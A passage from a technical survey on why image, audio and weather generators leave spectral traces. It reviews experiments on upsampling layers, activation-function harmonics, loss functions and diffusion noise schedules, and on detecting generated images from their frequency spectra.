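Better smoothing makes the images harder to recognise, which supports the view that upsampling contributes to the trace. But although the wider filter shrinks the false copy in the example by a further factor of 25, accuracy on the spectrum fell by less than two points. The weights of a classifier for the third version still formed a grid, and a small convolutional network recognised images from all three versions with 100 per cent accuracy. Either the learned layers amplify what remains of the copies, or part of the trace has another source. Each method was trained only once, so the small difference between the last two rows may be chance.

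### Changing only the last upsampling step

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, changed less of the network and tested many more versions. They reasoned that a generator's inner layers produce grids too small to represent the highest frequencies of the final image, so the error at those frequencies probably arises when the generator enlarges the image for the last time. They replaced only this step and left the other layers, the discriminator and the loss unchanged.

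The original step was a transposed convolution. The replacements inserted zeros, copied the nearest pixel, or took weighted averages of neighbouring pixels (bilinear interpolation). Chandrasegaran and colleagues combined each method with one layer of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 filters, or with three layers of 5 × 5 filters. Including the original, this gives 13 versions. They trained each version in three GANs with the same architecture but different losses, for 39 setups on CelebA at 128 × 128 pixels.

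All 15 setups with zero insertion, including the originals, had a distorted tail. Of the 24 with nearest-pixel or bilinear interpolation, 22 avoided the distortion. Filter size mattered little. The researchers judged the match by eye from plots of the average spectra, so borderline cases are open to disagreement. A detector of the kind Dzanic and colleagues designed, which uses only the tail, provides more objective evidence. After training on images from the original versions, it detected 68 to 99.9 per cent of the images from the zero-insertion replacements and at most 0.5 per cent of those from the interpolation versions.

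This is strong evidence against the idea that small filters alone cause the error, because both groups had the same filter sizes. It also shows that Durall and colleagues generalised too far from the autoencoder in which interpolation lost high frequencies. Photographs have little high-frequency energy, so a generator that tends to produce too little of it can still come close to matching their spectra.

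The result also makes it unclear whether the extra loss that Durall and colleagues proposed was necessary for their improvement. Their released code combined the loss with a new last step, which copied pixels and applied three layers of 5 × 5 filters. In two of the three GANs, Chandrasegaran and colleagues matched the tail with this last step alone.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment and found the same pattern with photographs of bedrooms and with an autoencoder for 512 × 512 images. In StarGAN, which alters existing photographs, for example by changing a person's hair colour, bilinear interpolation corrected the tail but copying pixels did not. The researchers do not explain the difference, but they did not need to in order to find counterexamples to the claim that the error is intrinsic. They state that changing the last step may not work in every generator.

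Correcting the tail did not improve the images by the usual measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares real and generated images using features from an image classifier. Lower values are better. In two of the three GANs, every zero-insertion replacement had a lower FID than every interpolation version, so choosing by FID would have favored the networks with the distorted tail. In one of these two GANs, FID ranged from 65 to 71 with zero insertion and from 74 to 94 with interpolation.

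Matching the tail also doesn't remove peaks elsewhere in the spectrum. The earlier layers of these generators still used transposed convolutions, and the second-to-last layer produces an output 64 values wide. If that layer adds a pattern that alternates from one value to the next, the pattern completes 32 cycles across the final image. For a pattern that runs straight across, this is a frequency of 0.35 on the scale from 0 to 1, far below the range from 0.75 to 1 that the researchers compared. The 22 successful setups are therefore evidence about the tail, but not about the kind of grid that Frank and colleagues found.

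### Correcting the error through the loss

A transposed convolution with a long enough filter can avoid the chequerboard, as the previous section showed for music decoders. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested whether training finds such filters. They removed the discriminator and trained a generator with squared error to reproduce ten images from ten random codes. They compared four upsampling methods, which were bilinear interpolation, pixel copying, zero insertion and reshaping. Reshaping computes several numbers for each position and rearranges them into neighbouring pixels.

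One set of images was artificial and had two equally strong frequency bands, at about 10 and 80 per cent of the maximum frequency. Generators that upsampled by interpolation learned the low band first. Those using bilinear interpolation never reproduced the high band well, while those that copied pixels eventually did. Generators that used zero insertion or reshaping learned both bands at about the same speed but made large errors at the highest frequency, which forms a chequerboard pattern. Bilinear interpolation ended with a squared error about 56 times that of zero insertion. Whether a generator learns low frequencies before high ones therefore depends on the upsampling method, even when the data and loss are the same.

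On small photographs of faces, all four methods tended to learn low frequencies earlier. Schwarz and colleagues attribute this to the squared error, which barely penalises errors at frequencies with little energy. Suppose one wave has a true height of 1 and the generator produces 1.1, while another has a true height of 0.001 and the generator produces 0.01. The second wave is ten times too high, but its squared error is about 120 times smaller. If the loss compares the logarithms of the power instead, the second error counts about 580 times as much as the first.

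Adding a loss of this kind removed the peak at the highest frequency for both zero insertion and reshaping, with little change in the pixel error for zero insertion. The filters could therefore have removed the pattern all along, but the original loss barely penalized it. Bilinear interpolation benefited less from the new loss, so a lack of high frequencies seems harder to correct than an excess. These tests used only ten images at 64 × 64 pixels, but one success is enough to show that a generator can use zero insertion without leaving a peak.

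In a GAN, the generator learns from the discriminator's feedback, so Schwarz and colleagues tested the discriminator separately. They replaced the generator with ten images whose pixels training could adjust directly. On artificial images, the discriminator's feedback corrected the low and high bands at about the same speed, but it did poorly at correcting frequencies with little energy. Since photographs have the least energy at their highest frequencies, this weakness looks like a bias against high frequencies. The discriminator's downsampling layers also left visible flaws in the adjusted images.

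StyleGAN2 provides further evidence that the generator's upsampling layers do not fully explain its spectrum. It uses bilinear interpolation, which should produce too little energy at high frequencies, but its average spectrum has a peak at the highest frequencies. Schwarz and colleagues continued its training with a second discriminator that saw only the average spectrum, and the peak remained on face images. They conclude that the design of the discriminator deserves more attention. Their experiments show that the discriminator's feedback is imperfect, but not that a better discriminator would remove StyleGAN2's peak.

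The size of this peak also depends on how researchers average the spectra. Schwarz and colleagues found it when they averaged the power of all images and then took the logarithm, but it was not significant when they took the logarithm of each image's power before averaging. Suppose nine images have a power of 1 at some frequency and the tenth has 1,000. The base-10 logarithm of the average is about 2, while the average of the logarithms is 0.3. A peak found by averaging first may therefore come from a minority of the images.

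### Harmonics from activation functions

Activation functions can put energy into the tail without any upsampling, because they add waves at multiples of the original frequency, called harmonics. When a ReLU sets the negative half of a wave of height 1 to zero, the result contains a constant, the original wave at height 0.5, and harmonics at every even multiple of its frequency. The harmonics at 2, 4 and 6 times the frequency have heights of 0.21, 0.042 and 0.018. Because the harmonics continue without end, some always lie above the Nyquist limit of a pixel grid and appear at false, lower frequencies.

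In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) redesigned StyleGAN2 to limit this effect, producing StyleGAN3. They wanted to fix a visible flaw in StyleGAN2's animations, in which hair or fur stays at fixed pixel positions while the face moves beneath it. They traced the flaw to aliasing from imperfect upsampling filters and from activation functions, which gives later layers information about the position of the pixel grid. They also found that the network tends to amplify even slight aliasing.

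StyleGAN3 treats the numbers in each layer as samples of a continuous picture. A ReLU applied to the continuous picture would create frequencies that the grid cannot represent, so an ideal layer would filter them out before sampling again. StyleGAN3 approximates this by enlarging the grid by a factor of two, applying the activation function, filtering out frequencies above the original grid's limit, and shrinking the grid again.

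For example, a row of 16 values can carry up to 8 cycles. If it holds a wave of 5 cycles, a ReLU creates harmonics at 10, 20 and 30 cycles, which appear on this grid as false waves of 6, 4 and 2 cycles. The strongest has height 0.21. A grid of 32 values can carry up to 16 cycles, so the harmonic at 10 appears correctly and the one at 20 folds to 12. The filter removes both. The harmonic at 30 still folds to 2 and survives, but its height is only 0.018.

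Karras and colleagues tested the generator by shifting its input and checking whether the output shifted by the same amount. Removing the temporary enlargement from the final design raised the squared error on this test almost 500-fold. The final design's FID was 4.5, slightly better than StyleGAN2's 5.1. The shift test shows that the design suppresses aliasing, but it does not measure whether the power spectrum has the right tail.

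The new design also produces regular patterns. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) describes bands in the skin texture of nearly every image in StyleGAN3's published selection, and nearly hexagonal patterns in one person's glasses. The bands did not appear in the StyleGAN2 samples. These observations were made by eye and the cause of the patterns is unclear, but they suggest that suppressing aliasing does not remove every trace of the architecture.

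### Spectral tail uplift

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, argue that activation functions leave a trace in nearly all image generators, whatever their upsampling method. They call it spectral tail uplift. The power spectrum S(ρ) of a photograph falls all the way to the highest frequency, ρ = 1. In generated images, it falls and then turns upwards near the end. They measure the rise as

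Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ),

where the minimum is over all frequencies from a chosen starting point ρ₀ up to 1. Δ is zero if the spectrum falls throughout. They found positive values in GANs, in diffusion models (which turn noise into images step by step), in models that generate an image piece by piece, and in photographs that had passed through autoencoders.

Their main experiments used the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model. They fed it photographs and pink noise, a random signal whose power falls smoothly with frequency. With the original weights and activation functions, Δ was 0.14 for photographs and 0.12 for pink noise. These values are logarithms, so the power at the end of the spectrum was 38 per cent above its minimum for photographs and 32 per cent above it for pink noise.

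They then replaced every activation function with one that returns its input unchanged, and kept the trained weights. Δ fell to 0.00 for photographs and 0.01 for noise, which shows that the upsampling layers, which stayed in place, do not cause the uplift by themselves. Using ReLU or a close variant instead increased Δ. This fits the harmonic explanation, because ReLU has a sharp bend, and the harmonics of a sharp bend weaken more slowly than those of the original smooth function.

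Li and colleagues also tested the same architecture with random weights. Δ was 0.06 for photographs and 0.04 for noise, less than half the trained values, so the architecture alone produces a weak uplift and training strengthens it. They repeated both experiments on eight more autoencoders and related encoders, where random weights greatly reduced the uplift or removed it.

Swapping the activation functions in a trained network may change the size and shape of its internal signals as well as their harmonics, because the network does not work properly with functions it was not trained with. The experiments show that the trained network needs its activation functions to produce the uplift, but not that a network trained from the start with different ones would also produce it.

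Li and colleagues also compressed the rebuilt photographs as JPEG files and still saw the uplift at quality 60. But they did not compare the results with real photographs compressed the same way, so some of the remaining uplift could come from the JPEG compression.

### What the harmonic theorem leaves out

The mathematical argument behind this explanation has two steps. Suppose the activation function is a polynomial of degree d, with leading coefficient a, and the highest frequency in its input is M. The output then reaches frequency dM, because multiplying waves adds their frequencies. If c is the strength of the input at M, the output's strength at dM is a·c^d. Li and colleagues then chain many layers together. Each layer first multiplies c by its filter's gain H at that frequency, so the strength becomes

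a · (H·c)^d.

After L layers, a wave of frequency k₀ has produced a harmonic at d^L·k₀. The proof is correct for this model, but the model's signal is continuous and so has no Nyquist limit, while every layer of a real decoder works on a grid.

The difference matters because harmonics on a grid do not keep rising in frequency. A row of 512 pixels can represent at most 256 cycles. If the activation function squares its input, a wave of 5 cycles becomes 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 160 cycles in successive layers. The next harmonic would have 320 cycles, which is above the limit, so it appears at 192 instead. The following layers move it to 128, then to 256, and then to 0, where it is a constant.

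Folding like this would scatter the energy across the spectrum. A small amount of added energy is most noticeable in the tail, where photographs have little, so folding could explain why a generated spectrum flattens. It does not explain why the spectrum rises, which probably requires trained filters that favour the highest frequencies. The theorem doesn't explain why training would produce such filters.

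The formula also predicts extremely small amounts of energy under simple assumptions. If a and H are both 1, d is 2 and the original wave has height 1, then c starts at ½ and is (½)^32 after five layers, which gives a power of about 5 × 10^−20. Larger gains can prevent this, but in the formula they quickly make the signal explode. The theorem leaves out the normalisation layers that control the size of the signals in real decoders, along with upsampling, attention (which lets distant parts of an image influence one another) and skip connections.

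Li and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say the theorem explains a mechanism and is not a complete model of a generator, and they note that filters can suppress the harmonics. The smooth function in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is not a polynomial either, although a polynomial can approximate it over a limited range. The theorem therefore only weakly supports the claim that all generators share this trace. The activation function experiments are much better evidence.

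### Why the 2021 and 2026 results differ

Chandrasegaran and colleagues conclude that errors in the high-frequency tail of the spectrum are not intrinsic to convolutional generators, while Li and colleagues expect the tail to rise in almost any trained generator with nonlinear activation functions. The 22 successful setups of 2021 contained such functions, so if those generators matched the tail all the way to the highest frequencies, the two conclusions conflict.

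The two groups measured different things, however. The 2021 comparison concerned the overall shape of the last quarter of the frequency scale, which the researchers judged by eye, while the 2026 measure is a small rise at the very end. A Δ of 0.12 means a rise of only 15 per cent in the size of the Fourier coefficients, the quantity plotted in 2021. Over the last quarter of the scale, the coefficients of photographs would fall by a factor of about three if they followed k^−4 throughout. A curve could match this fall reasonably well and still turn up slightly at the end. Li and colleagues present the uplift as a separate effect that remains in many models without zero insertion at the last step.

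The designs also support different conclusions. Chandrasegaran and colleagues retrained every network, so their results show what training can achieve with a given architecture. A single good match refutes the claim that no convolutional generator can reproduce the tail, but it does little to explain why a particular generator such as StyleGAN2 fails. Li and colleagues altered networks after training, which identifies the parts that produce the uplift in those networks but cannot show that the uplift is unavoidable.

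A direct test would be to train the same autoencoder twice, once with ordinary activation functions and once with the filtered ones from StyleGAN3, and compare Δ. If the uplift comes from harmonics that fold down from above the Nyquist limit, it should shrink in the second network. An easier check would be to calculate Δ for the 2021 generators, since Chandrasegaran and colleagues released their code and models. A value of zero in even one of them would show that a trained generator with nonlinear activation functions can avoid the uplift.

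## Experiments that change the training loss or the added noise

Some spectral errors may come from the training objective rather than the layers. Researchers can test for this by keeping the architecture fixed and changing only the loss or, in diffusion models, the noise added to the images during training.

### Why squared error removes unpredictable detail

Suppose a network has to predict a value x from some information z, such as a pixel from a compressed code. If the network's guess is g, the expected squared error is

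E[(x − g)² | z] = Var(x | z) + (E[x | z] − g)².

Var(x | z) is the spread of the values of x that are compatible with z, and no guess can reduce it. The other term is zero if g equals E[x | z], the average of those values, so this average is the best guess. The law of total variance says how much the best guess varies:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)].

The best guess therefore varies less than the truth, by exactly the amount of variation that z does not determine. The grey stripes in the first section are the extreme case, in which z determines none of the variation and the best guess does not vary at all.

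Each frequency component of an image is a weighted sum of its pixels, so the same equation holds for every frequency separately. Suppose a slow wave has a power of 100, of which 1 is unpredictable, and a fast wave has a power of 0.1, of which 0.08 is unpredictable. The best prediction keeps 99 per cent of the slow wave's power and 20 per cent of the fast wave's. Fine detail is usually harder to predict, so high frequencies usually lose the largest share of their power. The derivation doesn't depend on the network's layers or weights, so any network that minimises squared error loses this power.

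### Sensor noise in autoencoders

In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) apply this argument to the autoencoders of image generators. They treat a photograph as a picture plus random noise from the camera's sensor. If the compressed code contains the picture but no information about the noise, a decoder trained on squared error outputs the average over all possible noise, which is the picture without noise. Their proposition states that the rebuilt image then has no more power than the photograph at any frequency where sensor noise dominates, which they assume is the case at high frequencies.

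Nebioglu and colleagues describe the assumption about the code as empirically motivated, not guaranteed. Besides squared error, the losses of modern autoencoders include a perceptual term, which compares images through the features of another network, and an adversarial term from a discriminator. They argue that the noise still disappears, because the perceptual features are insensitive to it and a code with one-eighth as many positions along each side has no room for it. But a discriminator could push the decoder to generate new noise of the right strength, which would restore the power but not the original noise. The proposition does not cover that case.

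To check the idea, they passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 without generating anything. The correlation between an image's reconstruction error and how much high-frequency content it had was 0.94, and it was also 0.94 for the newer models SDXL and FLUX.1. They also studied inpainting, in which a model replaces part of a photograph. The spectrum of the untouched part shifts too, and the autoencoder alone accounted for 97.3 per cent of this shift.

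These checks indicate that the change occurs in the autoencoder, but not whether the autoencoder adds or removes fine detail. An autoencoder that added false detail to finely textured pictures could produce the same numbers. Li and colleagues found that the spectrum of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns upwards just below the Nyquist limit. The two findings are compatible, because a spectrum can lie below that of the photograph over a wide band and still rise at the highest frequencies.

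### A weather model with a changed loss

Weather forecasting gives a cleaner test, because researchers can compare each forecast with what happened. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) worked with GraphCast, a network that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and uses its own output as the input for the next six hours. Its forecasts are too smooth. If a forecast contains a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place, squared error counts the mistake twice, once where the storm was and once where the forecast put it, so a blurred storm has a lower error.

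Suppose that the true value has a variance of 1, and that the forecast has a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ,

which is smallest when σ = ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the best forecast has half the true amplitude and a quarter of the true power. Its error is 0.75, while a forecast with realistic amplitude and the same correlation has an error of 1. Subich and colleagues show that the rule holds at each spatial scale. They followed features about 400 km across while a coarser version of GraphCast trained, and the amplitude closely tracked the correlation. It fell early on, then partly recovered as the network became better at predicting that scale.

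Their new loss separates the two quantities. If P is the power of the forecast at some scale, Q the true power and c the correlation, the loss at that scale is

(√P − √Q)² + 2 · max(P, Q) · (1 − c).

Ordinary squared error has √(PQ) where the new loss has the maximum, so a network can reduce that error by shrinking P whenever c is low. With the maximum, shrinking P below Q doesn't reduce the loss. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the new loss is 1.25 at half the amplitude and 1 at the full amplitude.

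Subich and colleagues continued training a published version of GraphCast with this loss, without changing its architecture. The effective resolution, the scale down to which forecasts keep a realistic amount of variation, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. Predictions of tropical cyclone strength also improved. This took about 26 days on one graphics processor, while training comparable models from scratch takes about a year. GraphCast's layers were therefore already capable of producing the fine detail. The loss cannot make the atmosphere more predictable, so small features now have realistic strength but may be in the wrong place.

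### How noise sets the order in diffusion models

Diffusion models also train on squared error, yet their images can be sharp. Training adds random noise of varying strength to real images, and the network learns to estimate the clean image, or equivalently the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and repeats this with less noise each time. The early estimates are blurry averages, as follows from the equation above. The sampler, which carries out these steps, never has to output those averages, because the noise remaining at each step helps determine which plausible details appear.

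The order in which details appear follows from the power spectrum. Noise that is independent at every pixel has the same power, s², at every frequency, where s is its standard deviation. If the power of the image falls as A/f², the two are equal when A/f² = s², which gives

f = √A / s.

The image dominates below this frequency, and the noise dominates above it. Doubling the noise halves the frequency. For example, if noise of strength 0.1 hides everything above 64 cycles per image, noise of strength 0.2 hides everything above 32. Generation goes from high noise to low, so coarse structure appears first and fine detail last. This order applies to generating a single image, unlike spectral bias, which concerns the order of learning during training.

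*Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (Dieleman, 2024) plots this effect for a set of photographs. Their power fell with an exponent of 2.45, a little steeper than usual, so doubling the noise would divide the frequency above which noise hides the image by about 1.8 instead of 2. This relation holds only on average over many images, and the boundary between image and noise is gradual. It also fails for sound, because the average spectrum of a collection of speech and music peaked around 300 to 400 Hz. Growing noise hides the weakest frequencies first, and these are not always the highest. The coarse-to-fine order therefore comes from the statistics of images combined with flat noise, not from diffusion itself.

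In *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, Xiao, Yariv and colleagues (2026) found similarly steep spectra in the compressed codes that current image and video models generate. They therefore saved computation by running the early steps at low resolution and adding high frequencies only when they would emerge from the noise. Combined with using fewer steps, this made the image model FLUX.1-dev 5.8 times faster, while its score on ImageReward, an automatic estimate of human preference, fell from 1.10 to 1.06. Cutting the steps from 50 to 10 at full resolution gave a smaller speedup and a lower score, 0.98. The early steps evidently contribute little to fine detail.

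### Corrupting all frequencies at the same rate

The standard diffusion process hides high frequencies with noise earlier than low ones, and in fewer steps. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* that this harms the high frequencies. When the model undoes one step of noise, it assumes that the possible earlier values follow a Gaussian (a bell curve). This assumption is accurate if each step adds little noise relative to the signal.

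Falck and colleagues prove that the assumption can fail when a step adds a lot of noise. In their counterexample, a value is equally likely to be close to −1 or 1, and one step adds noise with a variance of 4. If the noisy value is 1, the original was near 1 with a probability of about 62 per cent and near −1 with a probability of about 38 per cent. A single bell curve cannot describe this, because its peak would be near 0.24, where the original value almost never lies. The proof concerns this artificial case and does not establish that images behave the same way.

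They therefore measured the effect on CIFAR-10. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and a Gaussian was 0.018 for one high frequency and 0.00031 for a low frequency. Both gaps are small, but errors can accumulate over many steps.

Their alternative, EqualSNR, gives the noise the same spectrum as the data, so all frequencies have the same signal-to-noise ratio at each step. Mathematically, this resembles standard diffusion on images with a flattened spectrum, although the network still receives ordinary pixels. The gap became 0.00013 at the high frequency and 0.00010 at the low one. The model also generated all frequencies together instead of going from coarse to fine.

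To compare the resulting images, Falck and colleagues followed Dzanic and colleagues in fitting a two-parameter curve to the high frequencies of each image and training a simple classifier on the two parameters. The classifier separated real from generated images with 62 to 65 per cent accuracy for the standard process and about 52 per cent for EqualSNR, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A statistical test detected a difference between real and EqualSNR images in 10 to 16 per cent of trials, at a threshold that would give 5 per cent if there were no difference. A small mismatch may therefore remain, and a stronger classifier might find more.

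They also tested images of 46 to 50 white dots placed at random on black, where only fine detail matters. The standard model generated too many dots on average, and EqualSNR generated the right number.

The two processes performed about equally on ordinary photographs. The FID scores below (lower is better) are from 1,000 generation steps, using the better of two noise schedules for each process.

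| Images | Standard noise | EqualSNR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| CelebA faces, 64 × 64 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Churches, 128 × 128 | 20.1 | 19.8 |

EqualSNR did worse on faces and slightly better on the other two sets. With 50 steps it did better on all three, with an FID on churches of 19.4 against 29.4. This fits the theory, because fewer steps mean more noise per step and a poorer Gaussian approximation. However, Falck and colleagues' sampling algorithm is deterministic and does not draw from a Gaussian at each step, so the proof does not apply to it directly, though they state that a similar problem arises there.

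EqualSNR also changes the loss by dividing the squared error at each frequency by the data's variance there, so a wave with 1/65 of the variance counts 65 times as much. The improvement at high frequencies may come from this reweighting as well as from the changed noise, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The network kept a standard design, so its architecture had not been the obstacle at high frequencies.

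### Noise with a chosen spectrum

Jiralerspong, Earnshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models Through Frequency-Based Noise Control*, tested other noise spectra. They hypothesize that a diffusion model best learns the information that the noise erases. They split the noise into low-frequency and high-frequency bands and trained models with nine mixtures, from 10 per cent low and 90 per cent high to the reverse. An equal mixture is standard noise.

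Standard noise gave the best results on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on CIFAR-10. On WikiArt, a collection of paintings, a mixture with 60 per cent low-frequency noise reduced the distance between real and generated images from 0.162 to 0.135. This distance is computed from different features than the usual FID, so it is not comparable with the numbers above. The improvement is only about one and a half times its standard error over three runs, and this mixture was the best of several, so chance could explain it. Extreme mixtures were clearly worse than standard noise. With 90 per cent high-frequency noise, the distance on CIFAR-10 was 2.5 times as large.

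The noise can also be changed after training, because some samplers add fresh noise at every step of generation. Davidson, Issachar and Benaim (2026), in *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling*, changed only the spectrum of that noise. They first measured the spectra of images from a generator trained on ImageNet. A sampler that added no fresh noise produced too much energy at low frequencies and too little at high ones, while a standard sampler with fresh noise produced too little at all frequencies. Both samplers used the same weights, so changing the sampler alone can alter the spectral trace.

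Their own sampler keeps the total amount of fresh noise fixed but directs more of it to frequencies the model has not yet settled. This brought the spectrum closer to that of real photographs, though it still did not match exactly. FID fell from 8.26 to 6.27 for SiT-XL/2, which generates compressed codes, and from 11.88 to 8.31 for JiT-H/16, which generates pixels directly. A company could make this change without retraining its model, and an investigator who relied on the exact level of the spectrum would then be comparing new images with an outdated reference.

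### Spectral terms in the loss of diffusion models

Chandran, Roque dos Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Regularization for Diffusion Models*, left the noise and the sampler unchanged and added a term to the loss. By Parseval's theorem, squared error depends only on the total error, not on how it is spread over frequencies. The added term compares the strength of each frequency in the estimated clean image with that in the real one, using absolute differences instead of squares. Other versions also compare phase, or use wavelets, which are short waves confined to one part of the image.

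They first trained models on 64 × 64 chequerboards, which have their energy at a few high frequencies. Models trained with the ordinary loss produced smoothed patterns whose energy leaked into neighbouring frequencies. Adding the extra term made the patterns sharper and their spectrum closer to the true one, though they were still not pure black and white.

The effect on strong image models was small. Chandran and colleagues continued training published models for five optimisation steps. The FID stayed at about 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and typically fell by 0.02 to 0.07 on animal and human faces, for example from 2.56 to 2.49. This test was too short to show how far the spectrum would move with more training.

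The experiments on DiffWave, a diffusion model for speech, used 150,000 training steps. The Fréchet Audio Distance, which compares real and generated sound in the way FID compares images, fell from 1.99 to 1.46 in the best of twelve settings but rose in two. A direct measure of spectral error improved much less, from 1.217 to 1.171 at best, so the gain in audio quality is only weak evidence of a corrected spectrum.

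There is also a theoretical reason why a larger spectral weight isn't necessarily better. The sampler relies on the network's estimate being an average over the plausible clean images, and at high noise levels that average should be blurry. A loss that rewards realistic sharpness in every estimate pulls the network away from that average.

### Chaotic systems with a known spectrum

Simulations of physical systems have a spectrum that researchers can calculate precisely. Chakraborty, Mohan and Maulik (2025), in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, used this to test a loss that groups frequencies into bands. For each band it adds

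(1 − (E + ε) / (T + ε))²,

where E is the energy in the prediction, T the true energy, and ε a small constant that makes nearly empty bands count less. Because the loss uses a ratio, a 10 per cent error costs about the same in a weak band as in a strong one. They kept the squared error as well, since energy alone says nothing about phase.

One test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in one dimension. The network and data stayed the same, and only the loss changed.

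| Loss | Forecast error | Relative error of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.211 | 2,283 |
| With spectral term, ε = 10⁻⁶ | 0.131 | 1,081 |
| With spectral term, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 0.139 | 79 |
| With spectral term, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.146 | 1.6 |
| With spectral term, ε = 0 | 0.163 | 0.36 |

The network must have produced thousands of times too much energy at some scales to reach a relative error of 2,283, because a prediction with no energy in a band has a relative error of only 1 there. The true solution has almost no energy at these scales, so the excess adds little to the squared error. GraphCast, also trained on squared error, had the opposite problem and made unpredictable detail too weak. The forecast errors varied so much between simulation runs that the differences in the forecast-error column are uncertain, but the differences in the spectrum are far too large to be chance.

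Chakraborty and colleagues also repeated Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with ten sine waves, using the same network size but a different pattern of amplitudes. The best weight for the spectral term reduced the final squared error from 0.202 to 0.018. A weight fifty times smaller gave no improvement (0.206), so the weight needs tuning.

On two-dimensional turbulence, a convolutional network trained on squared error became unstable when it ran for many steps on its own output. With the spectral term, it kept the right distribution of energy for 900 steps, but its predictions did not correlate significantly better with the true flow. Small differences in a chaotic system grow until the exact state is unpredictable, and a loss on the spectrum cannot change this. On a simulated flow around an aircraft wing, the ordinary network already had nearly the right spectrum, and the spectral term helped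 only marginally.

### Errors that survive a new objective

Changing the objective corrected the amount of energy at a frequency much more reliably than it corrected the detail itself. GraphCast regained its small-scale variation and the turbulence model kept a realistic spectrum, but neither could predict the unpredictable details. Autoencoders face a stricter limit, because if the code contains nothing about a photograph's sensor noise, no loss can train the decoder to restore it. The decoder can at most learn to add different noise of the same strength, so its output would match the original's spectrum but still differ from it pixel by pixel.

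Some wrong amounts of energy also survived, such as StyleGAN2's peak on faces, which Schwarz and colleagues could not remove with a second discriminator.

Music decoders are the main untested case, because Afchar and colleagues used the same loss in all four of their DAC runs. A loss that penalised narrow spikes might shrink the row of peaks. The experiment would be simple, because the positions of the peaks can be calculated from the strides before training, so the loss could target exactly those frequencies.

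## Measurements on images and music from released generators

Retraining a network can show what causes a spectral trace, but the companies behind most widely used generators release only the output. So researchers collect many images or songs from one generator and look for features the samples share.

### Averaging the remainders of 1,000 images

A trace is usually much weaker than the picture that contains it, so the standard method removes the picture first. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models*, took the method from earlier work on GANs, which had borrowed it from camera forensics. A denoising filter f estimates the content of an image X_i, and subtracting the estimate leaves a remainder:

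R_i = X_i − f(X_i) = F + W_i.

F is a pattern that all images from the generator share, and W_i is a random part that differs from image to image. If the random parts are independent, averaging N remainders leaves F unchanged and divides the typical size of the random part by √N, or about 32 for 1,000 images. Any regular pattern then appears as peaks in the Fourier transform of the average.

*Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023), a later study by the same group, computed a power spectrum for each remainder and then averaged the spectra. Averaging the remainders themselves reveals only patterns that occupy the same pixels in every image, because patterns in varying positions cancel. Averaging power spectra also reveals patterns whose position varies, but the random part no longer cancels and settles at a constant floor.

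Suppose the random part has a power of 1 at every frequency and the shared pattern has a power of 0.01 at one of them. Averaging 1,000 remainders reduces the random power to about 0.001, so the pattern is ten times stronger. Averaging 1,000 power spectra instead leaves the random power at 1, with fluctuations of about 0.03 that hide the pattern. A generator may therefore show no peaks in the averaged power spectra but still have them in the spectrum of the averaged remainders.

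### GANs and early diffusion models

In 2022, Corvi and colleagues found strong peaks for the GANs ProGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, and for two generators that combine an autoencoder with a transformer. The diffusion models GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion also had strong peaks. The peaks were much weaker for ADM and DALL·E 2, two diffusion models from OpenAI.

Images with weaker peaks were harder to detect. Corvi and colleagues trained a detector on Latent Diffusion images and tested it on smaller, compressed images. Given one real and one generated image, it rated the generated one as more likely to be fake almost every time for Stable Diffusion, but only 82 per cent of the time for ADM and 74 per cent for DALL·E 2.

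The 2023 study covered 15 generators and linked the positions of the peaks to how much the decoder enlarges the compressed code. In two versions of Latent Diffusion, the decoder makes the code four times wider and higher. Their peaks lay at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel, and the pattern repeated every four pixels. Another version enlarges the code by a factor of eight, and its peaks lay at multiples of 1/8. The argument about repetition in music decoders predicts these positions. The two versions with a factor of four were trained on different photographs, ImageNet and celebrity faces, but their patterns differed only slightly.

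The enlargement from code to pixels does not explain GLIDE's strong peaks, because GLIDE has no decoder that does this. ADM and DALL·E 2 also lack one, and their peaks were weak. All three models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and enlarges it again. Its upsampling layers can produce peaks, and the measurements do not show why the peaks were strong only in GLIDE.

Corvi and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no generator was free of artifacts, although some recent ones had reduced their spectral peaks. Images from those generators usually still had a regular pattern in their autocorrelation, which measures how similar pixels are at a given separation. After strong JPEG compression of Stable Diffusion images, the compression's own regular pattern completely hid the generator's.

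### Newer studies of images

*Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the average spectra of photographs and diffusion images. The spectra were very similar at low frequencies and differed more at higher ones. Images generated with more sampling steps were closer to photographs, which agrees with Falck and colleagues' finding that the standard process performs worse with few steps.

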